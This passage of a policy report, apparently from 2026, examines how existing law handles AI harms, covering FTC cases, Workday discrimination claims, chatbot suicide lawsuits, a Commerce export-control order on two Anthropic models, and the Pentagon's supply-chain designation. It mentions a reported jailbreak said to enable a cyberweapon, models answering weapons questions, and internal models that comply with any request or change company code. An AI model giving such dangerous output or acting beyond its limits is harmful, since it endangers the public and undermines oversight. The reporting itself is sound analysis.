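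The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, came closer to the strong claim in 2025, when Congress was debating whether to stop states from passing AI laws. Like Dickinson, it argued that general laws can adapt to new technology. For example, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body reminded firms in 2024 that its ordinary rules applied to AI, and added no new ones. Judges have also punished lawyers for filing briefs that cite cases a chatbot invented. Existing law covers both examples more easily than most because they involve professionals who already need a licence and can lose it. Cato also accepted that some old rules might fit AI badly, and suggested that regulators temporarily lift rules for companies testing new products.

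State attorneys general have mostly made the modest claim and then filed lawsuits based on it. *US federal, state officials fighting AI cyber threats with existing laws* (Miller, 2026) reports that they are applying privacy and consumer protection laws to AI incidents. State legislators have been less satisfied with existing law, introducing more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and passing almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Nearly every state now has a law against sexual deepfakes made without the person's consent.

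### Britain, Australia and India

Britain has relied on existing regulators for longer than most countries. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the policy to 2018. The bodies that already oversaw fields such as finance and communications would regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. In 2021, ministers acknowledged that many existing rules were not designed for modern technologies and that separate regulators might contradict each other. The government nevertheless asked regulators in a 2022 policy paper to prefer guidance and voluntary measures, and in a 2023 white paper it gave them five principles with no legal force.

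The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for companies that develop the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill. A parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. Until then, Britain will govern AI mainly through the powers of its existing regulators.

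In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including testing, record-keeping and human oversight. It dropped that approach in its *National AI Plan* of December 2025, choosing instead to rely on existing laws and regulators, with a new AI Safety Institute to look for gaps.

India's technology ministry reached a similar view in its *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which concluded that existing laws could deal with many of the risks and that a separate AI law was unnecessary for now. But it also listed laws that needed review. For instance, India bans tests that reveal a fetus's sex because some parents use the results to decide to abort girls, and the ministry worried that people could use AI to get the same information from medical scans. In February 2026, about three months after publishing the guidelines, the government amended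 its internet rules to require labels on AI-generated images, audio and video.

Britain's policy cannot get a final score before 2033, or the other two before late 2035. India's already needs the label "with amendment".

### Fraud and false advertising

In September 2024 the FTC announced cases against five companies in a sweep called Operation AI Comply. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* notes that FTC staff described three of the five as old-fashioned business-opportunity schemes. A fourth, DoNotPay, had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The company paid $193,000 and agreed not to make such claims without evidence. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which said its software could identify AI-written text with 98 per cent accuracy. The FTC alleged that the software was 53 per cent accurate on non-academic writing.

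In these cases, the FTC compared each company's promises with what its product did, as it had done with privacy policies since the 1990s, so it did not need a new legal theory.

The case against Rytr, the remaining company in the sweep, was more ambitious. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could produce customer reviews. The FTC argued that the tool probably helped users post fake reviews, not that Rytr had posted any itself. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) describes the settlement, in which Rytr accepted a ban on offering such a service. Two of the five commissioners dissented, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman in January 2025.

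On December 22, 2025, the FTC set the order aside on the grounds that the alleged facts did not violate the law and that the order burdened innovation, contrary to President Trump's AI Action Plan (Inside Privacy, *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*). An FTC official said it was wrong to condemn a service merely because it "potentially could be used in a problematic manner" (MLex, *US FTC sets aside Rytr order, says it unduly burdens AI innovation*, 2025). Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* predicts that the agency will now want evidence of harm to consumers before it calls an AI product unfair.

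Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* notes that the FTC still promises to pursue companies that use AI to break the law or that exaggerate what it can do. So the change mainly affects companies whose customers misuse a general tool. Like the SEC on crypto, the FTC reversed itself before any court decided which reading of the law was right.

Customers can also win without an agency's help. In November 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to a grandmother's funeral, that he could claim a discount after the trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in February 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812 for negligent misrepresentation.

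Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the statement and OpenAI warned users about errors. Dickinson is probably right that libel law can cover a chatbot's mistakes, but this ruling suggests that a clear disclaimer may often defeat the claim.

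Old law is weakest against criminals whom the police cannot find. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. Fraud law plainly covered this but did not prevent the loss. The FCC's ruling on AI-generated voices is also weakest against callers who cannot be found.

### Discrimination and *Mobley v. Workday*

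American employment law forbids deliberate discrimination. It also forbids some practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group without a good reason, which lawyers call disparate impact. Suppose a program recommends 50 of every 100 applicants under 40 but 30 of every 100 older ones. The older group's rate is 60 per cent of the younger group's, which suggests a problem. Calculating this requires the applicants' ages and the program's recommendations, and a rejected applicant usually doesn't have that information about the others.

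Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says employers using Workday's software turned him down for more than 100 jobs. He sued Workday in February 2023. Because Workday sells software and would not have been Mobley's employer, the court first had to decide whether discrimination law applied to it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be the employers' "agent" if they had handed it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates, but that it was not an employment agency, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed a nationwide group claim for applicants aged 40 or over.

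Workday then disputed the law's reach in a different way, arguing in January 2026 that the age discrimination statute gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim, HR Dive reports. Two federal appeals courts had agreed with that reading, but a 2017 ruling from Lin's own court had not. Workday said *Loper Bright* had undermined that ruling. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that an order in March changed little, and the age claim was still in the case that November. Workday also failed to get claims under California law thrown out, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

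The dispute is now mostly about proof. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs want to add classes for race, sex and disability. On November 10, 2026 Workday asked Lin to stop them from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments:

- For most of the people who joined, there is no evidence that Workday's AI scored them at all.
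- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday and others had handed over did not include it.
- Applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

These are one side's arguments, and the court has not ruled on them, but they show how hard it is to prove such a case when companies hold the records and applicants can't tell whether a program assessed them. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued. Some of that time may be the plaintiffs' fault. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026) reports that the judge accused their lawyers of unreasonable delay, which they denied.

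Agencies, which can demand records that applicants cannot get, have done better. In December 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition to spot shoplifters. It alleged that the system had often flagged innocent customers, especially in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas. But Rite Aid had used the system from 2012 to 2020, so the order came more than three years after it stopped. In July 2025 Massachusetts obtained $2.5 million from the student lender Earnest, after alleging that its automated lending model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

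But two of the federal agencies that signed the 2023 joint statement now do much less to enforce the laws behind it against biased software, although those laws remain in force. The EEOC supported Mobley in court in 2024 but removed its AI guidance from its website in January 2025. That April, President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

A new statute would not automatically solve the problem. Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers have proposed at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. A lender cannot always approve equally qualified people at the same rate in every group and also make its risk scores equally accurate for every group. Human recruiters are biased too, so restricting the software could make some decisions worse.

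### Injuries involving chatbots

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let Garcia pursue product liability claims about the app's design, rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. Conway also declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

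Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. In January 2026 it and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others on undisclosed terms. The lawsuits led to a settlement within 15 months and probably contributed to a safer product. But no jury reached a verdict and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, so other judges do not have to follow it.

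OpenAI faces many more cases. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued the company that August. By December 1, 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco was overseeing 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one of the newest, Charbel Habib alleges that ChatGPT steered his 15-year-old son Mathias towards dark philosophical ideas and did not end the conversation or alert anyone when Mathias wrote about suicide.

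A central question in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, whereas people injured by a service generally have to prove negligence. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service. The families say it is a product with a defective design, because OpenAI put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. They have also sued for negligence, so their cases could continue if they lost this argument, but would be harder to win. Either way, they have to show that the chatbot helped cause the death, which was also the hardest issue in the social media trials.

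Section 230 may matter less here than it did for social media, because a chatbot composes its own replies, but OpenAI has other defences. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A victim's widow, who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

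On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own state courts, following Florida, which sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main allegation as that the company deceived parents and others by telling them its products were safe when they were not. The states also object to OpenAI's collection of children's data, and Iowa has a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents.

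A deception claim avoids the argument over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, and the states generally don't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. But the claim depends heavily on what OpenAI said. A company that promised less would be harder to sue, much as websites without privacy policies were in 2000.

### Studies that tested the coverage

The lawsuits are a poor sample because people with small losses or no evidence rarely sue. Two studies were more systematic and reached different conclusions.

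For its report *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, commissioned the law firm AWO to test UK legal protections. AWO's lawyers worked through hypothetical cases in which AI managed workers, assessed mortgage applications or gave advice about welfare benefits. They asked in each case whether existing rules would prevent harm and whether someone who was harmed could realistically get a remedy. They found the protection uneven and often ineffective. People might never learn that an AI system had affected them, and some regulators lacked the powers or information to act for them. Going to court could cost more than most people can afford.

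A real British case went much as AWO's analysis would suggest. Uber Eats removed Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, from its app in 2021 after it repeatedly asked him for selfies to check his identity and its software failed to match them. He brought a race discrimination claim, with support from his union and Britain's equality commission, and received a settlement in 2024. The commission was concerned that the company had given him no clear way to challenge the decision. Few couriers could have pursued a case for that long without such help.

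Australia's Treasury reviewed the national consumer law by consulting businesses, consumer groups and lawyers. Its final report, in October 2025, found that the law's broad duties generally suited AI products, but favoured clarifying some points, such as when software counts as goods and when as a service.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the Treasury examined one broad statute and mainly asked whether its words and remedies applied to AI, while AWO covered several fields of law and traced each step an injured person would take to get help. AWO's scenarios were invented, so they show where protection could fail but not how often it does.

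The EU has already rewritten its 1985 product liability law. The new rules treat software, including AI, as a product and apply to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These changes would answer OpenAI's main argument in San Francisco and make it easier for the families to obtain evidence. They would not help Mobley, because the law does not cover discrimination.

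### Where the old law falls short

| Case | Old law | Result by early December 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Ban on deceptive practices | $193,000 and limits on advertising | 5 months from announcement to final order |
| Air Canada | Negligent misrepresentation | About C$812 | 15 months from the chatbot's error |
| Rite Aid | Ban on unfair practices | Five-year ban on facial recognition | More than 3 years after use ended |
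| Workday | Employment discrimination law | No trial | 3 years 9 months since filing |
| Character.AI | Product liability and negligence | Private settlement | 15 months from filing |
| OpenAI, San Francisco | Product liability and negligence | No verdict | 15 months since the first suit |

Existing law handles false advertising and simple misstatements well because the promise is usually public, and an agency or customer can compare it with what the product did. Although the sums recovered are small, many of the losses are small too.

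In discrimination cases, American courts have so far accepted that the law can apply to the software's maker. But applicants cannot prove a pattern of discrimination from records they have never seen. Requiring companies to keep those records and tell people when software has assessed them would help more than another ban on discrimination. In the chatbot cases, the families often have records of the conversations but have more trouble proving what caused a death. Even a successful claim can only compensate them afterwards.

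## Export-control and procurement law applied to frontier AI in 2026

In June 2026 the US government used an old law to cut off access to two AI models before anyone had shown that they had caused harm. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its two most powerful models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

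The FTC penalised Facebook only after years of alleged privacy violations, whereas the Commerce Department got what it wanted within hours. But no statute expressly lets an agency license AI models, so Commerce's order depended on whether the wording of export law covers them.

### How the order worked

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 through its Export Administration Regulations. The regulations cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, and require companies to get a licence to send some of them to some countries.

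BIS usually adds new controls by publishing a rule. It can act more quickly by sending one company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on certain exports at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but had never used one to restrict every foreigner in the world.

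The order could apply inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If an American company gives controlled blueprints to an Indian engineer in its San Francisco office, the regulations treat this as an export to India. The rule covers releases of technology or source code to anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident.

Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the 2018 Act, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

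The second provision was a poor match for an order that also applied to Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown's lawyers accepted that the models' reported capabilities gave some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but they knew of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

### Weights, answers and access

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to advise the Justice Department on national security, thought Commerce's authority was at least plausible. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he separated three things the government might be trying to control.

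The first is a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model, so sending them abroad is much like sending a file of technical data. The Biden administration put some weights on the control list in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. The weights of Fable 5 never left Anthropic's servers when customers used it, so a control on weights alone would have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers the company might need to fix a security problem.

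Export law might also cover a model's answers. The regulations define "technology" as certain information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* had argued before the order that the company running a model is probably the exporter of its answers, even if a user tricks the model into giving them. The Law Reform Institute, a research group, had asked models from four American developers straightforward questions about weapons. Every model gave information that would probably count as controlled under the separate regulations on arms exports, though nobody checked the answers by building anything.

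This argument supports controls on particular answers, such as working code for a cyberattack. But Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers.

The last possibility is that access itself is an export. A person in Toronto who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if the user does not receive the software or the technology behind it. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that, according to BIS's explanation in a 2016 rule, merely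 potential access to technology does not release it.

The essay considers Commerce's possible answer that access to a model could eventually give a competitor much of what is in the weights, through distillation. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the replies to train another model, which Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. But under the existing regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs is not a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should be treated differently.

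The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January 2026, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that existing law did not cover such use. The bill does not prove this, because legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt. But members of Congress had introduced a version of it in 2024, along with another bill that would have let BIS license exports of AI systems. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* concluded at the time that BIS lacked a clear legal framework for regulating either remote access or AI exports.

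Rozenshtein wrote on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to guess at its legal basis. The published text makes the government's authority look weaker than he had reason to think. Export law applies most clearly to model weights, but a control on weights would have left the public service running. Only a ban on access could shut it down, and Commerce had told companies for 17 years that remote access was not an export. A judge would no longer have to defer to Commerce's new reading, and those years of contrary guidance would count against it. The government's best hope in court would have been judges' reluctance to second-guess national security decisions.

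### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said a partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work, and that officials imposed the order only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

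Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws. The technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic also said officials had described the evidence to it only verbally. It argued that if withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak became the general standard, no developer could release new models.

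Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call", as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the government had made its own assessment and pointed to a testing centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing that assessment. Anthropic had an obvious interest in minimising the problem, and the administration was already fighting the company in court over another matter.

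### Controls designed for shipments

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that export controls were the wrong tool even if the danger was real. Inspectors can track a machine by its serial number and visit the site where a customer installed it, but a user of an online model may have given only an email address and can hide their location with cheap software. The order also did not stop an American from asking the model a question and forwarding the answer abroad.

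Universities and defence contractors routinely keep controlled files from foreign staff, so R Street goes too far in saying that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. But those institutions know who their staff are, whereas Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. The deadline was part of the difficulty, since Anthropic told customers that it could not separate out foreigners on short notice. With more time it might have checked passports, as crypto exchanges do, though users could still have shared the model's answers with foreigners.

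R Street also objected that the government had left other companies' models alone. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, the order took Fable 5 away from legitimate users without denying much to a hostile intelligence service. If Sacks was right about the cyberweapon, a worldwide shutdown is easier to defend, because a company cannot take back an attack tool once someone has it.

### How the order ended

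On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Anthropic said the organisations operated or defended critical infrastructure. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards for releases, but the letter did not explain how the company had dealt with the jailbreak. Fable 5 was still restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

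Commerce lifted the restrictions on general access around the end of June, roughly two and a half weeks after imposing them. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, had already sued in Washington on June 23. It asked the judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported, and argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the 2018 Act. It also argued that a separate emergency-powers statute protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

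Legion dropped the case once foreign users had access again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge ruled on whether access to a model is an export. A future challenger will have fewer arguments than in most cases against agencies, because the 2018 Act exempts export controls from the main statute under which courts review agency decisions. The challenger would have to argue mainly that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Act or violated the Constitution.

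### Whether Commerce skipped a step

Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences. Kessler told the House committee that they had not reviewed the June order and did not have to, because BIS does not necessarily use that process for "is informed" letters.

This answers only part of a question that two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress had already put to Lutnick. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked about the provision on emerging technologies. They understood the Act to require consultation between agencies and a public notice before Commerce identifies a technology as one it may control. If they are right, Commerce must complete those steps before it sends a letter, however quickly it can send one. Commerce can reply that interim controls would be useless if it had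 to wait for that process to finish, and no court has decided who is right.

Kessler expected more rules on model releases, but he told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He added that AI companies now knew BIS had tools to limit their models if they ignored the government's voluntary testing framework. This closely resembles the informal threats that Tim Wu defended in 2011. It may well work, because few companies would risk losing their best product for two weeks to find out whether Commerce has the power.

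### Renting chips instead of buying them

BIS faced much the same problem with chips. American rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced ones, but not from renting time on them in other countries' data centres. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that this gap followed from the 2009 opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations.

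The House bill would have dealt with this directly by letting the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require licences for remote access. Before the Senate acted, BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19. The rule leaves the meaning of "export" largely unchanged and controls the sale of the chips instead. A seller now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

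The threshold is 12 million units of a measure called total processing performance. One of Nvidia's H100 chips scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. The rule does not apply to commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls this "a logical extension of existing controls", since it already required a licence to sell such chips to Chinese companies. Its usual legal basis for export rules is a section of the 2018 Act that authorises it to regulate exports, re-exports and transfers, as it described in an earlier rule (BIS, 2025). That basis is much safer than the June order's, because nobody disputes that a chip is an item or that shipping it to Malaysia is an export, and export law has long allowed officials to ask what the buyer will do with it.

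The argument is weaker for chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after it has received its chips, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the bureau's statements about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "contestable". The rule does not obviously cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, because those chips were never exported. The House bill would still add to existing law in that case.

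The process was more open than in June. BIS published the text and is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, although the rule took effect immediately. It also said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work. As of early December, no one appears to have sued over the rule.

The same rule formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights from the control list. That was the only entry covering weights, the part of a model that export law fits best, and Commerce removed it five months after using export law to shut down two models. Commerce could still control weights through another letter or a new rule.

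### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The administration and Anthropic were already fighting a case over procurement law. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow the mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had never given to an American company. This prevented defence contractors from using Claude in their military work.

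The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk twice, under two statutes that lead to different courts. A defence procurement law covers the risk of an "adversary" sabotaging a military system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers sabotage by "any person", so it is easier to apply to an American supplier. Companies challenge decisions under the 2018 law directly in the D.C. Circuit (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic challenged the designation under the procurement law in a federal trial court in California.

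Judge Rita Lin suspended that designation in March and struck it down on August 27. She ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, and wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which Lin thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

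The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the second designation, because the harm to Anthropic was mostly financial and judges should not manage how the military gets AI during a conflict, MeriTalk reported. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon had to try less intrusive measures first and could simply have stopped buying Claude (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). After Lin's ruling, the government told the appeals court that the two designations were separate decisions and that her reasoning did not apply to the second.

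On September 25 the appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

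The majority was right that a company that runs or updates a model can change how the model behaves, whereas a company that sells a rifle cannot later stop it from firing. However, the same is true of most cloud software, so this reasoning would let the Pentagon designate almost any software supplier it disagreed with. Neither statute addresses whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, which was the subject of the dispute.

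### Separate scores for reach, fit and process

In 2026, whether an agency had followed the steps the law requires was often as contested as what the law covered, but the four tests do not include it.

| Action | Reach | Fit | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Weak for access, stronger for weights; no court has ruled | Poor, because Anthropic could comply only by shutting out everyone | Disputed; no court has ruled |
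| November rule on remote use of chips | Strong for new shipments, less certain for chips already abroad; no court has ruled | Too early to judge | Published, but in force before comments closed; no court has ruled |
| Designation under the defence procurement law | Struck down in August, mainly on free-speech grounds | Poor, because it did not address the disputed uses | Struck down as retaliation |
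| Designation under the 2018 procurement law | Upheld in September; rehearing requested | Poor, for the same reason | Upheld in September; rehearing requested |

The Pentagon's judgment about the defence procurement law counts as a failure unless the government wins on appeal. The other three cannot get a final score before 2036, though a court could reject any of them sooner.

Courts may never rule on the June order, because Commerce withdrew it and Legion dropped its case. If Commerce cites the order as a precedent the next time it restricts a model, judges may give it as little weight as the D.C. Circuit gave the FDA's 1987 warning about smokeless cigarettes, which nobody had challenged.

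## Severe risks from frontier AI and the limits of existing law

American law forbids most of the worst things a person could do with a frontier model, such as attacking a power grid or making a biological weapon. But it mostly applies after someone has acted, and it imposes few duties on the company that built the model. This is a serious weakness when the harm could be too large to compensate.

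### A survey of existing powers

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, looked for statutes that the US government could use to track and license AI chips and the training and release of frontier models. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* gives "no" as the short answer to whether existing law is enough for this.

The survey deliberately includes some far-fetched options. For instance, a 1934 communications statute lets the president close or seize certain electronic devices in a national emergency, and those devices might include the computers in a data centre. LawAI says no president has used that power.

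Each of the more realistic options would address part of the problem. The government could write safety conditions into its contracts, but a company could avoid them by giving up federal money. The FTC can order companies to supply information for an industry study without accusing them of wrongdoing, but it has little experience with weapons. Export law generally exempts freely available software, so it usually cannot stop a company from posting a model's weights online.

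LawAI set a high standard by judging existing laws on whether they could support a full licensing system, which is not the only way to control severe risks. But in AI, officials have mostly used the law it ranked first, the Defense Production Act, to collect information, which is a much smaller task than licensing.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to keep industry supplying the military, and has since widened its definition of "national defense" to include many other emergencies. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act. The Commerce Department had mostly used it for one-off surveys of particular industries and last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

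President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further, telling the Commerce Department to require continual reports from developers of the most powerful models. The reports were to cover training, who held the models' weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Commerce said it had begun requiring reports by January 29, 2024, but did not publish the details. In September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

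This duty suited frontier AI unusually well because it applied whether or not a company released its model. Critics argued that the Act was meant to increase production, not restrict it. LawAI found that argument dubious but thought it unusual to use the Act so aggressively in peacetime. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush had said that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would intrude on American business owners and workers. No court settled whether the Act could be used this way.

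President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and Commerce never finished its rule. Section 705 is also temporary. In 2019 Congress renewed it until September 2025, so using it after that requires another renewal and a new presidential order.

### Attacks with a model's help

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which a court convicted Robert Tappan Morris, also covers hackers who use AI. The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act makes it a crime to develop a biological agent as a weapon or to knowingly help a foreign state or organisation do so. It also lets the government ask a judge to stop such conduct in advance.

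LawAI considers whether officials could use that power to stop a company from releasing a model that would help terrorists. Nobody has brought such a case over a general-purpose tool, and a judge might doubt that the company was "knowingly" helping anyone. Other federal rules control who may possess dangerous pathogens, but they hardly apply to software that explains how to make them.

Officials have a fair chance of learning about a dangerous model before its release. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements are voluntary, and officials learn little from them about what people do with a model after downloading its weights, because the developer can no longer monitor its use.

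### Models that never leave the company

A company can use a model for months without releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why this can be more dangerous than a public release. Employees may use versions that comply with any request, and may let these versions change the company's code or start training new models. Customers, outside researchers and journalists can spot problems in a public product but cannot see an internal one.

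The old laws that apply to internal AI models are general ones, such as negligence and workplace safety law. Export rules may also restrict foreign employees' access to a model's weights. None of these laws requires a company to test an internal model for catastrophic risks or to tell the government what the model can do. Regulators see much more in some other industries. Federal inspectors work inside nuclear power plants, and drug companies must submit their trial plans to the FDA before testing a drug on people.

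Employees could warn the government, but ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report a violation of the law. An engineer who reports a dangerous but legal practice may have no protection.

### Losing control of a model

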